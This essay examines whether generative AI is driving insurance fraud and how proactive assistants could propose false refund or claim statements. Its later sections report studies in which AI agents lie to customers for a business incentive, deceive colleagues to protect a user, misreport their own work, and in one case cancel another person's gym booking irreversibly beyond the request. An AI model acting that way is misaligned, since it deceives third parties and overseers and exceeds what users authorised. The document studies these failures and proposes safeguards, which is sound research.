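Insurance customers can make money by using a chatbot to improve a claim, and some people in the industry say that AI is corrupting them. In *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, an opinion piece for the trade magazine Insurance Post, Hughes (2026) called on insurers and technology providers to act as more customers use generative AI for help with claims. A day earlier, *Axa's Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud* (Hughes, 2026) reported a similar warning from Karl Parr, a claims director at the insurer Axa, who wants opportunistic fraud to become socially unacceptable.

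The headline describes customers who form a new intention to deceive because of ChatGPT. The warning is about a change in readiness: if fraud becomes normal, even customers who have never used a chatbot may be more willing to pad their claims. Insurers' figures can't easily confirm either change, since they mostly count detected lies.

### What insurers have caught

Aviva (2026) detected at least 18,400 suspect claims in 2025, a record, worth £233 million. Aviva's *Fraud on the rise but fraudsters facing the consequences* (2025) had counted just over 6,000 fraudulent claims in the first half of the year, worth just over £60 million. The full-year count is about 50% higher than double the first-half count, but the full-year figures are Aviva's first to include the brands of Direct Line, another large insurer, which it bought that July. A company that gains millions of customers will find more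 fraud even if nobody becomes less honest.

Aviva's figures are easier to compare without Direct Line, and on that basis home insurance fraud rose 15%. Often, customers with a genuine claim exaggerated the damage, the repairs or the value of their belongings, which is the sort of lie an otherwise honest person might tell. But Aviva does not attribute the rise to AI, which it mentions mainly in connection with motor claims. It also blames a few dishonest loss assessors, who handle claims for customers, for inflating some property claims.

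Other insurers report increases too. Admiral's *The White Lie Effect* (2026) covers motor, home and travel claims. *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* (Recamara, 2026) gives Allianz's total, and *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026) gives Zurich's. The Association of British Insurers (ABI) publishes totals for the whole industry. Its *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top 1 billion* gives the total for 2024, and *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts* (Hughes, 2026) gives the ABI's total for 2025.

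| Who | Period | Fraud detected | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 2024 | 98,400 claims, £1.16bn | Number up 12%, value up 2% |
| Whole industry | 2025 | £1.34bn | Number down, value up 14% |
| Aviva | 2025 | 18,400 claims, £233m | Not comparable |
| Admiral | 2025 | £86.8m | Value up 71% |
| Allianz UK | 2025 | 34,200 cases, £174m | Value up 10.5% |
| Zurich | 12 months to autumn 2026 | 4,359 claims, £109.3m | A record |

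Industry figures show that insurers found fewer fraudulent claims in 2025, though the claims were worth more in total. This doesn't fit well with the view that AI is corrupting ordinary customers. If chatbots were drawing large numbers of them into fraud, insurers should be finding more fraudulent claims, most of them small. The number did rise in 2024, but exaggeration, the most common type of fraud, grew by 10%, slightly less than fraud as a whole.

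The total value of detected fraud mostly reflects large frauds. Fraudulent claims at Zurich averaged about £25,000 each, and Allianz reported surges in staged crashes and in ghost broking, the sale of fake or invalid policies. If 100,000 previously honest customers each added £300 to a claim, the extra £30 million would raise the industry's total by only about 2%, even if insurers caught every one.

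However, the number of detected fraudulent claims can fall even when more people are lying, because insurers will miss more fakes if the fakes get better. Suppose customers submit 10% more fraudulent claims while the share that insurers catch drops from 30% to 26%. Insurers would then report about 5% fewer fraudulent claims. Detected fraud can also rise without more lying when detection improves, and Admiral credits better detection for part of its 71% rise.

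Insurers can also wrongly accuse honest customers. Sarah Durkin, director of investigation at a firm that examines claims for insurers, raises this concern in *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). As people worry more about AI fakes, investigators may reject more genuine photographs, and some of those could be counted in the fraud figures.

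Even the industry totals change after publication. The ABI first counted 84,400 fraudulent claims for 2023, according to Recamara, but used 88,100 when it compared that year with 2024. It later raised the value of fraudulent claims for 2024 from £1.16 billion to £1.18 billion, the figure given in Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*.

Customers may also have reasons to cheat that have nothing to do with AI. In Verisk's *Unveiling the art of deception in the digital age* (2024), James Burge, head of counter fraud at Allianz, says that need is replacing greed as the motive for fraud, partly because of the rising cost of living. Aviva also says people often cite cost pressures to justify exaggerated motor claims. Someone who pads a claim because she can't pay her heating bill might use a chatbot to write it, but her need for money would better explain why she decided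 to cheat.

### Padded claims before chatbots

Axa was worried about exaggerated home claims long before generative AI. According to Insurance Times' *False home insurance claims rise 17% year-on-year*, Axa estimated that 200,000 people had exaggerated a claim in the previous year, by an average of £607. That was roughly 29,000 more people than the year before, an increase of about 17%.

The 17% is an estimate for a single year, so exaggeration may not have been growing steadily at that rate. Still, it shows that Aviva's 15% rise in home fraud isn't unusual enough to need AI as an explanation. Evidence that AI increased fraud would have to show a larger rise than would have happened without it.

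Axa's estimate also suggests that insurers miss most exaggerated home claims. In 2024 the industry detected 18,700 fraudulent property claims. If about 200,000 people a year still exaggerate home claims, insurers catch fewer than one in ten. Tens of thousands of customers could start or stop exaggerating without clearly changing the number of claims detected.

Only 45% of the people in Axa's survey considered it dishonest to exaggerate a claim, and 48% thought it acceptable to claim with somebody else's receipt. Another result was that 43% did not think it dishonest to damage something deliberately and claim for it. That is hard to believe, and some people may have misread the questions. Even if only half as many people really held these views, many customers were ready to mislead their insurer before AI could help them.

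In Admiral's 2026 survey, 25% of respondents said they had been tempted to inflate a claim and 13% admitted to having done so. If the second group is part of the first, about 12% were tempted but held back. An AI tool could most easily create new intentions to deceive in this group, because its members already know what they could gain. How many it would sway depends on what stopped them. An image generator could help someone who lacked a convincing photograph, but it would do less for someone who felt ashamed of the idea.

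### Photographs and receipts

Insurers, employers and retailers often accept a photograph instead of inspecting the item itself. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the American law firm Debevoise, points out that employers reimburse expenses based on photographed receipts and insurers pay for damage they have seen only in photographs. Realistic AI images make photographs a weaker deterrent to false claims than receipts were for French taxpayers who claimed gifts to charity.

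The cases insurers describe look mostly like old frauds, some done with new tools. Admiral lists five recent claims with digitally altered or misused pictures. In one, the customer used an AI filter to make a designer watch look damaged. Two others involved damage added in Photoshop, one used photographs of luggage from the internet, and in another the customer changed a car's number plate in a picture to claim for the same damage twice. Aviva's cases from early 2025 include a photoshopped document dated 31 November and pictures of a phone and watch that the claimant had copied from the web.

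People who went to this much trouble had already decided to deceive. If they use an image generator next time, they will be substituting one method of deception for another. But these are only the cases that insurers caught and chose to publicise, so they provide little evidence about customers whose fakes were convincing, or about honest people who began cheating only when it became easy.

False claims for damage also happen outside insurance. Walker (2026), in *Airbnb Host Tries To Scam Guest With An AI-Created Image*, describes an Australian host who demanded A$1,700 from a guest and sent a picture of an overflowing toilet as proof. The guest posted the picture on Reddit, where other users found a Google watermark that suggested AI had generated it. The guest later reported winning the dispute. The account comes only from the guest, and it does not show whether the host would have invented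 other damage without an image generator.

There are few reliable figures on how often people fake refund photographs or expense receipts. The closest comes from Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 American adults who owned a smartphone, computer or tablet. Of these, 41% said they knew someone who had used AI editing tools to alter or create a photograph, video or document for financial gain. The examples in the question included insurance claims, product returns and online sales.

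Far fewer than 41% of people may have done this themselves, because many people can know the same culprit. Suppose each person would hear about it if any of 100 acquaintances had done it, and that culprits are spread evenly through the population. Then 41% of people would know a culprit if only about one person in 190 had done it. The question also covers online sales, where some people may only have brightened a photo of an old sofa.

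### What people say they would do

In Verisk's most widely quoted finding, 36% of survey respondents said they were at least somewhat likely to improve a claim with a small edit that broke the insurer's rules. The share was 55% among Generation Z, 49% among millennials, 28% among Generation X and 12% among baby boomers. Verisk (2026) announced this as one in three consumers being willing to consider digitally altering a claim image or document.

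Some of those edits would deceive nobody. Brightening a dark photograph of a real dent may break a rule, but it helps the insurer see the damage. When Verisk asked which changes were acceptable, 52% accepted adjusting a photograph's brightness or contrast to make damage easier to see, and 41% accepted repairing a blurry one. Far fewer accepted changes that would mislead an insurer: 15% accepted exaggerating damage, 13% creating a picture of damage that never happened, and 11% altering the amounts on an invoice or receipt.

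Even a customer who says she would be "somewhat likely" to exaggerate a claim has not formed an intention to do so, because she has no claim to make, no money at stake and no commitment to act on her answer. Her answer is better evidence of readiness, though still imperfect. Some people may present themselves as more honest than they are, while others may casually agree to something they would never do with a real policy at risk. In the same survey, 60% expected that a person caught altering a photograph or document would face legal action or criminal charges.

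The age gap doesn't show that AI has made young people less honest, either. Young people in any decade might be more willing than older people to bend the rules, or today's young people might take "small edit" to mean something more innocent. Verisk could separate these explanations by asking half of each age group about AI editing and the other half about exaggerating the same damage in words. If young people were equally willing to do both, AI would not explain the gap. A survey that asked identical questions in 2016 and 2026 would also help.

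Verisk sells fraud-detection services to insurers, so it benefits when they worry about manipulated pictures. Its announcement recommends more connected systems and shared intelligence, which are close to what it sells. Insurers also have reasons to publicise fraud, since they want to deter customers from trying it and to explain why they examine claims closely. These interests influence which questions companies ask and which answers reach a headline, though they don't make the figures false. Verisk's announcement says 49% of consumers accept cropping out unrelated parts of a photograph, but the study itself gives 39%.

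In a separate Verisk survey of 300 insurance professionals, 98% agreed that AI editing tools were driving a rise in fraudulent pictures and documents. This belief is widespread in the industry, but these professionals mostly see claims, not what customers would have done without the tools. More than half also thought that at least 50% of policyholders who alter a photograph or document don't realise that it may count as fraud.

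Admiral similarly found that 27% of people didn't know what counts as insurance fraud. In Verisk's *Opportunistic claims fraud a growing challenge and how insurers are tackling it*, an industry expert says many people exaggerate "naively", without realising this is fraud. Such a person may still be trying to deceive. If a man knows his camera cost £300 and claims it cost £450, he wants the insurer to believe something false, even if he doesn't know that this is fraud.

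Chatbots can also lead customers to make false statements they believe. The Korea Times (2026) reports that South Korean insurers have received complaints, apparently drafted with generative AI, that cited nonexistent laws or misinterpreted real ones. One still contained the asterisks that ChatGPT uses for emphasis. Customers who trusted the chatbot were not deceiving anybody, even though their complaints were false. An insurer that counted such cases as AI-assisted fraud would overestimate how many honest people chatbots had made dishonest.

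### What customers believe about each other

Verisk also asked how often people use AI to manipulate documents for insurance claims. Of the consumers surveyed, 33% answered "often" (defined as 21 to 50% of the time) and 29% answered "very often" (more than half the time). The 62% in Verisk's summary combines these two groups.

These guesses are probably far too high. Only 13% of the people in Admiral's survey admitted to ever inflating a claim, with or without AI. The two surveys come from different countries, and some of Admiral's respondents may have lied, but for most claims to contain an AI fake, far more people would have to cheat than admit it.

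An exaggerated belief could still affect behaviour. Someone who thinks most customers cheat may feel less ashamed of cheating too, and may assume that an insurer can't punish everyone. She may also feel that honesty costs her money, since 69% of Verisk's respondents thought fraudulent claims would raise everybody's premiums. She could then easily come to see a padded claim as a refund of what other people's cheating has cost her. If these thoughts permanently weaken her moral reluctance, she will be more willing to exaggerate with or without AI.

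Warnings about an epidemic of fraud may therefore work against Parr's aim of making fraud socially unacceptable. A headline that one in three consumers would alter a claim makes the practice look fairly ordinary. A message that most people find exaggerating damage unacceptable would also be true, since 65% of Verisk's respondents said so, and it would be less likely to normalise cheating.

Believing that others cheat can lead more people to cheat, which reinforces the belief, but the effect doesn't necessarily grow without limit. Suppose 10 claimants in 100 exaggerate, and one more joins them for each ten-point rise in the percentage of claimants people believe are cheating. If news reports raise that belief from 20% to 50%, three more claimants will exaggerate. Even if everybody learns about those three, the belief rises by only three points, which adds 0.3 claimants per 100. The next round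 adds 0.03, and the total settles at about 13.3. The number of cheats would grow without limit only if each new cheat led at least one more person to cheat.

*Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies* (Gächter and Schulz, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that widespread rule-breaking goes with personal dishonesty. The study gave a private die-roll task to 2,568 young people in 23 countries and compared the results with an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in each country. People from countries with more rule-breaking claimed more money. The index used data from 2003, when the participants were too young for their own dishonesty to have contributed to the rule-breaking it measured.

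Something else, such as poverty or weak courts, could have caused both by encouraging corruption among officials and teaching children to take what they can. The index also measures how much rule-breaking a country has, whereas Verisk asked what people believe about it. However, Mann and colleagues (2016), in *Cut From the Same Cloth*, tested people in five countries with different levels of corruption and found that they cheated to a similar extent. The study by Gächter and Schulz makes it plausible that living among cheats erodes honesty over many years, but it can't show that a few years of hearing about AI fakes would do so.

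People might also become more ready to lie by lying repeatedly. In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, Garrett and colleagues (2016) had people advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. People's overstatements grew over the rounds when overstating paid them at the partner's expense, but not when only the partner gained. Brain scans of some participants showed that activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, weakened as the lies continued. A larger drop predicted a larger increase in the next lie.

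The researchers took this as a sign that people were getting used to lying and felt less bad about it. But the amygdala also responds to things other than guilt, including novelty, and people may have learned that nothing happened when they lied. Small lies also don't always lead to big ones. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis et al., 2017) reports four experiments in which 873 people could pay bribes in a game. People were more likely to commit serious bribery when they could do it straight away than when they had to work up to it through smaller acts.

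If repetition does make people readier to lie, expense claims offer more opportunity for this than insurance claims do. Many employees file expenses every month, while many people go years between insurance claims, which gives any unease about lying time to return.

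## How an assistant comes to propose a deceptive step unasked

The insurance customers who faked pictures of watches and luggage had to open an editing tool and tell it what to do. As of late 2026, some assistants read a user's messages and purchases and propose the next step without being asked, and that step may include a false statement.

### Proactive features in late 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, agents that keep working for a user between conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), users give a dot a goal, connect it to their apps and define what it may do on its own. Since late October, dots have also been able to text some American users updates they may want. In December OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a challenge to a rival assistant from Meta.

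OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that dots will "find ways to help before you ask". In one example, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

Google has similar features. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google expands Gemini Intelligence and Proactive Gemini Actions with November Pixel Drop* that Pixel 10 phones now make personalised suggestions and can order groceries or book rides. Bonggolto (2026) reports in *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* that Google's agent can also shop and phone businesses, and that it became free in November.

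OpenAI's dots ask for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Between conversations, they can review connected apps but not change anything in them (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*). These limits should keep a dot from sending a false claim on its own initiative, but not from drafting one and offering it to the user.

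### From a price drop to a false refund request

Suppose that in OpenAI's television example, which involves no dishonesty, the shop matches prices for 30 days after purchase and the user bought the television 34 days ago. An assistant has to read the records, infer what the user wants, generate possible actions, rank them, show one, and carry it out if the user accepts. Products differ, and one AI model may do several of these steps at once, but a false statement can enter at any step.

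The assistant may misread the records. If the television arrived five days after the user ordered it, the assistant might take the delivery date for the purchase date and draft a request that wrongly puts the purchase inside the 30 days. A user who trusts the draft sends the shop a false statement without meaning to deceive anyone. The records can also contain the user's bad habits. OpenAI promises that dots learn to "get things done your way", and an employee may round up every mileage claim. An assistant that learned this habit could propose a rounded-up figure next month. That employee was already deceiving his employer, so the suggestion would only make it easier to continue.

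The user has not stated a goal, so the assistant has to infer one. The goal could be to find out whether the shop owes the user $300, which the 30-day rule settles, or to get the $300 back, in which case the rule is an obstacle. An assistant that helps with insurance claims could likewise aim to report the damage or to get the largest payout. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. Although he had only asked whether this was possible, the agent moved him up by cancelling another member's booking, and it could not undo the cancellation.

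With $300 as the goal, the assistant could generate several actions:

- Tell the user that the 30 days have passed.
- Ask the shop for an exception and give the true date.
- Request a price match and say the user bought the television "this month".
- Report an invented fault, return the television and buy it again for less.

The third stretches the truth by a few days, and the fourth is a plain lie. A filter for obvious fraud might remove the fourth but leave the third, which more users would probably be willing to send.

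The third option could beat the honest ones in the ranking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, a help page for an earlier feature that the company has since retired, lists the signals that feature used to choose topics, including saved memories, connected apps, direct feedback and thumbs up or down on earlier suggestions. A thumbs up shows that the user liked a suggestion, whether or not it was true. OpenAI also put every topic through safety checks. The page doesn't show how much each signal counted, and dots may work differently.

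A system that ranks drafts by how often users accept them can favour a false draft even if most users dislike lying. Suppose 100 users see a request that says the purchase was 34 days ago, and 30 of them send it, because the rest expect the shop to refuse. Another 100 see a version that says "this month". Of the 50 who notice the error, 45 reject the draft and five send it. Of the 50 who don't notice, 30 send it. The false draft gets 35 acceptances and the honest one 30, so the system learns to show the false one, even though only five of the 35 senders intended to deceive the shop.

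There is some evidence that people can approve less of a more accurate assistant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and randomly assigned about 400 people to the resulting assistants for a policy discussion or feedback on emails. One assistant was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, this assistant was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the model without special instructions. People still rated it as less respectful and less satisfying.

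In the same study, an assistant told to agree with almost everything answered the simulated user's questions correctly only 9% of the time, but people did not rate it significantly higher than the ordinary model. People may therefore not always prefer more flattery, and a company that ranked by approval might lose some accuracy without ending up with the most dishonest assistant possible. The study also concerned the assistant's manner over a whole conversation, whereas a user accepts or rejects a refund request within seconds.

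Once the assistant has picked a draft, the way it shows the draft affects what the user agrees to. A notification that reads "Request your $300 refund?" leaves out the false date, and a user may approve the request without opening it. OpenAI's coding tool Codex can suggest the user's next message, and pressing tab puts the suggestion in the message box without sending it, so the user has time to read it first. However, some people in a study of writing assistants by Bhat and colleagues pressed tab before they had finished reading. The user also sees only the draft the assistant picked and may not realise that an honest request was possible.

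The last point at which the assistant might lie is after the user has approved the refund request. The shop may ask when the customer bought the television, and the assistant has to answer. The user hasn't approved this answer and may never see it. If the assistant gives a false date, it deceives the shop without any human having intended it. Researchers have tested agents in this position more than in any other.

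### Tests of agents that nobody told to lie

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduced KnownLieBench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for a company. The 112 cases cover matters such as refunds, security deposits and debt collection. In 64 of them, a written rule gives the customer a right that the company would rather not honour, such as a refund to a bank card instead of store credit. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was owed, and they scored only the cases it answered correctly, so ignorance can't explain a false denial.

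In one version, the agent's private instructions gave it a business reason to avoid the refund but did not mention lying. In another, they told it to deny the customer's right and make up an explanation. A second AI model played the customer. The researchers tested 18 models, and these eight show the range of results with a distrustful customer:

| Model | Lied with only a business incentive | Lied when told to |
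|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 98% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 86% |

Across all 18 models, agents lied in about a quarter of conversations when given only the incentive and in about 69% when told to lie. Making the customer more trusting hardly changed how often the agents lied, but it made their lies more likely to succeed.

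The two columns relate to different routes to deception. A model like MiniMax-M2.7, which rarely lies unless told to, would mostly enable users who have already decided to deceive. A model like DeepSeek V4 Pro often lies just because a lie would be useful, so it seems more likely to suggest one to a user who had not thought of it.

GPT-5.5 did not lie in any of its conversations under the incentive, but there were at most 192 of them, too few to rule out occasional lying. A model that lied in 1.5% of such conversations would have about a one-in-20 chance of not lying in any of 192.

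The agents in this test also worked for the company, so their lies hurt the customer. A personal assistant works for the customer, who would benefit if it lied to the shop. Training a model to treat customers fairly may do less to stop it from cheating a shop on a customer's behalf.

Taraz and colleagues tested agents that did act for individual users. In their simulated office, four employees have their agents divide up some work over a workplace chat. Private messages show that two of the employees, Alice and Carol, want to avoid their colleague Bob because he has harassed them, but one of them has to work with him. Their agents have only an instruction to "handle" the matter and a general rule against revealing what employees have said in private. When another agent keeps asking for reasons, Alice's or Carol's agent can lie, reveal the secret, decline to explain or give in.

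The main results come from 140 agents running on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After reading the messages, 135 of them adopted the goal of avoiding Bob, though nobody had told them to. Of those, 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task. Another 66 said only true things but gave them in place of the real reason. The remaining 28 did not deceive anyone. Only eight of the 41 made up their claims outright. Most of the others started from something true, such as a project Alice had really worked on, and drew a conclusion that other messages contradicted. The "this month" in the refund request is a similar kind of lie.

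The researchers then added an instruction never to lie on Alice's behalf. It did not reduce false claims (30 against 28 agents in 100), and the rate of misdirection was similar (34 against 38). In 20 of the original 41 cases, the agent noted in its written reasoning that its claim was false before making it, and in 18 of those it then argued the doubt away. One agent first reasoned that calling Carol "strong" for the task would contradict the evidence, then concluded that this was "not a lie". With the new instruction, the number of agents that made a false claim without first noting that it was false rose from 9 to 16. Taraz and colleagues suggest that the instruction led agents to skip the doubt but still lie, though they acknowledge that the effect is small.

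Asking for discretion seems to have led more agents to deceive. Without any rule about private information, 38% of agents got through the discussion without deceiving anyone, compared with about 20% of agents given a rule. Designers can't avoid this conflict between discretion and honesty by dropping the rule, because an assistant that reads its user's mail has to be discreet.

In a further experiment, a colleague offered Alice's agent a meeting at the only time Bob was free, so the agent could accept the meeting and then claim that Alice was busy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 8 of 10 runs, though 11 of its 20 agents in the main experiment had made no deceptive statement. The comparison isn't exact, because this experiment had a stricter rule about private information, which may account for part of the difference. When Alice had no reason to avoid Bob, agents usually offered to move the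 meeting. People who rolled a die several times similarly lied more when an extra roll had given them a number to report.

All of this evidence comes from one unusually sympathetic scenario. Many people would tell a white lie to keep a colleague away from someone who had harassed her. Agents might be less willing to mislead a shop over $300. Taraz and colleagues don't claim that their rates apply to other scenarios.

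Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, covered far more situations, with 1,532 pairs of tasks in 28 professional fields. Each pair had a neutral version and one that added a reason or an opening to deceive. This could be pressure, such as the threat of replacement after a missed deadline, or an incentive, such as a better ranking. It could also be an opportunity, such as a system that takes the agent's word that it has reviewed a file, or a conflict between two goals. An agent deceived if it misrepresented facts it had in front of it, for instance by reporting a successful download after an error message. Results for five of the nine models show how much the added condition mattered:

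| Model | Tasks with tools: neutral | With added condition | Long tasks: neutral | With added condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 37% | 2% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% | 36% | 58% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 36% | 53% | 79% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6% | 55% | 3% | nearly 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24% | 81% | 22% | 99% |

In the tasks with tools, incentives raised deception the most for eight of the nine models. Opportunity raised it for all nine, and pressure had the weakest effect on seven. A proactive assistant would rarely face threats, but a chance to save its user money is an incentive, and a shop that doesn't check purchase dates is an opportunity.

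Claude Opus 5, the only model Xu and colleagues tested this way, did not deceive more when it had more reasons to. It deceived in 59% of tasks with an incentive alone and in 19% with all four conditions, because it refused far more often. The researchers think the combination made the manipulation easier to recognise. If so, an assistant might refuse to take part in an obvious fraud but still change a date by a few days to help a refund request.

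In the two large tests, Claude Sonnet 5 lied to customers in about 2% of conversations under a business incentive, but misrepresented its work in 36% of the tool tasks and 68% of the coding tasks with an added condition. The tests count different things. KnownLieBench counts specific false claims to customers, which a model may recognise as lies more easily than overstated reports of its own work. The rates near 100% on long tasks probably also reflect how strongly those tasks push a model towards deception. A single honesty score would therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves as a personal assistant. None of the three tests included GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots at their launch.

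### Lying to others and proposing a lie to the user

These tests measure what agents tell customers, colleagues and the people who receive their reports, not how often an assistant suggests that its own user deceive somebody else. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with and flatter users, comes closer but starts from something the user has already said. ChatGPT-5.5, for instance, endorsed most people's plans for a charity donation. Approving a user's padded claim is different from proposing that the user pad it.

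Assistants could propose deceptive steps less often than agents acting alone take them, because a proposal puts the false statement in front of a person who knows the facts and can object, and models may be more careful when someone is about to read their work. The rate could also be higher, because a draft hasn't yet deceived anyone and a model may treat the decision to send it as the user's responsibility. In one of the simulated offices, an agent noticed just after posting a claim that it was false, but left it up because it was useful. The agent admitted this only to its user, Alice, who could then go along with the lie.

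Researchers could measure how often an assistant proposes deception unasked by giving it simulated mailboxes of receipts, mileage logs and insurance letters without a specific task. They would then check its suggestions against the records. An honest request would succeed in half the mailboxes, and only a false one would succeed in the rest. Asking the assistant a neutral question about the 30-day rule, like those in KnownLieBench, would show whether a false suggestion was a lie or a misreading. If one suggestion in 1,000 were deceptive, researchers would need about 3,000 suggestions to have a 95% chance of seeing a deceptive one.

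To learn whether such drafts create new intentions to deceive, researchers would then have to show the drafts to people with real money at stake. They could compare how many of these people knowingly gave the shop a false date with how many did so in a group that saw no suggestion and could write whatever it liked.

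## Design choices and rules for suggestions that could prompt a lie

Developers don't need to wait for the results of such an experiment to change how an assistant drafts refund requests and insurance claims. Several changes are easy to make, and indirect evidence supports some of them. Each also makes the assistant a little slower or less useful, mostly for people who were never going to lie.

### Where the facts in a draft come from

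The simplest change is for the assistant to ask for the facts before drafting anything. If a user wanted help with a claim for a stolen bicycle, it would ask how old the bicycle was, what it cost and what condition it was in. A user who wants to exaggerate then has to think of the exaggeration and type it herself. In the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, about 95% of people who typed their own numbers were honest.

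No one seems to have tested whether asking first makes people more honest. The closest research is about people who rely too much on AI when making decisions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews several remedies, including having people decide for themselves before they see the AI's answer. It also reports that explaining the AI's advice does not reduce reliance by itself and can increase it. A note explaining why a draft values a laptop at £900 might therefore make people more likely to accept the figure.

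The wording of a question also affects whether it prompts a lie. "Did you buy the television in the last 30 days?" reveals which answer benefits the user, while "When did you buy it?" gives less away. Reading the date from the receipt avoids the problem. Asking takes time, since the user may have to answer six questions instead of tapping once. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith list unnecessary check-ins during simple tasks among the faults they want Claude to avoid.

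A stricter rule would stop the assistant from adding any factual claim that did not come from the user or the user's records. If the user never mentioned the bicycle's condition, the assistant would leave a gap in the draft instead of calling it excellent. Software could link each date, price and description to a receipt or message, and highlight anything without a link.

Such restraint might reduce exaggeration but also make drafts less popular, since milder drafts were less popular with the political writers studied by Röttger and colleagues. Gao and colleagues tried a gentler approach with 149 Indian and American participants, showing some of them an overview of the AI's supposed values before they wrote with its help. Those who saw the overview took about 20% less of their text from the AI. The study did not measure honesty, and people can exaggerate without AI, so a similar notice on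 a claim form might do little to make claims more honest.

The rule doesn't stop a user from supplying a false fact or an assistant from misleading a shop by leaving out the purchase date. If applied too strictly, it would also keep the assistant from looking up the current cost of replacing a discontinued laptop, which many honest claimants need to know. The assistant could still give that figure if it named the source and marked the figure as an estimate.

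### Goals, defaults and bans

An instruction such as "Get me the biggest refund you can" leaves the assistant to decide what to tell the shop. A developer could require more explicit instructions, including the reason for the refund and the date of purchase. In the die-roll experiments, about 25% of people who had to write out rules cheated, compared with 85% of those who set a dial.

Spelling out the details and asking for approval may not be enough. Engelmann and colleagues found that calling the far end of the dial "cheating" restrained people more than showing them which numbers that setting would falsify. A button that inflates a claim should therefore have a name like "claim more than it was worth", though a developer willing to use that name would probably remove the button instead.

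Requiring explicit instructions burdens people who use an assistant because they don't know the rules. Frequent requests for approval can also backfire. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published guide to how its models should behave, warns that asking users to approve trivial steps could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". An assistant should probably ask only about statements that affect how much money the user gets.

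Another option is to have the form open blank by default, with the assistant available only when the user asks for it. Fewer people would see a suggestion that gave them the idea of lying. Many users might not miss the help, since most participants in the die-roll and tax experiments said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. However, those experiments did not test defaults.

Barring AI assistants from filling in insurance claim forms would mainly hurt people who struggle with forms, such as those writing in a second language, who might give up on money the insurer owes them. As a compromise, customers could enter the amounts, dates and descriptions themselves while the assistant fills in addresses and policy numbers.

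Developers can also forbid particular false statements. In the die-roll tests, this worked better than general reminders about honesty. An insurer knows what its own form asks, so it could tell its assistant never to propose a value higher than the one the customer entered.

Even that ban has a drawback, because a customer who typed £60 instead of £600 needs someone to point out the mistake. The assistant could ask her to check the figure without suggesting another. The insurer could also use ordinary software to compare the final draft with the customer's answers. This check would not depend on the AI model following an instruction.

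### Promising to be honest

An honesty pledge leaves the draft alone and works on the user's decision. It reminds people of the standard just before they could break it, and it turns a lie into a broken promise as well. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) tested 21 pledges on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants played a tax game like the one in the delegation experiments, declaring what they had earned from a sorting task, and the researchers knew the true amounts. A preprint of the study, *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good* (2024), gives the results for each pledge, including these:

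| Pledge | People who underreported | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| To give honest information in this study | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| The same, "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 28.8% | 21.2% |
| The same, as "an honest person" | 27.8% | 17.9% |
| The same, after a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 21.5% | 12.0% |
| To give honest information when reporting income from the sorting task | 18.5% | 11.6% |

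Ten of the 21 pledges clearly increased the share of income that people declared, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective one named the exact act, reporting income from the sorting task. It reduced the share of people who underreported by about 13 percentage points compared with no pledge. Lying was just as easy with or without the pledge, so the pledge must have changed what people decided. Appeals to trust or good character had much less effect.

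The ranking of the pledges is less certain. None did significantly better than the plain promise of honest information once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. The pledge with the largest estimated effect, out of 21, probably also ranked first partly by chance, and correcting for this reduced its estimate from 8.5 points to 7.4. The group without a pledge read nothing about honesty, so a reminder without any promise might have worked just as well.

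The most effective pledge raised declared income by 12.6 points when people had to retype it and by 5.0 when they ticked a box, though retyping made little difference for most other pledges. Pledges also worked slightly better immediately before people reported their income than before they started sorting. An assistant could apply both findings by having the user type "I bought this television on 2 October" just before it sends the refund request. A general promise beneath a long draft would be less effective, because a user who hasn't read the draft can make the promise sincerely and still send a false statement.

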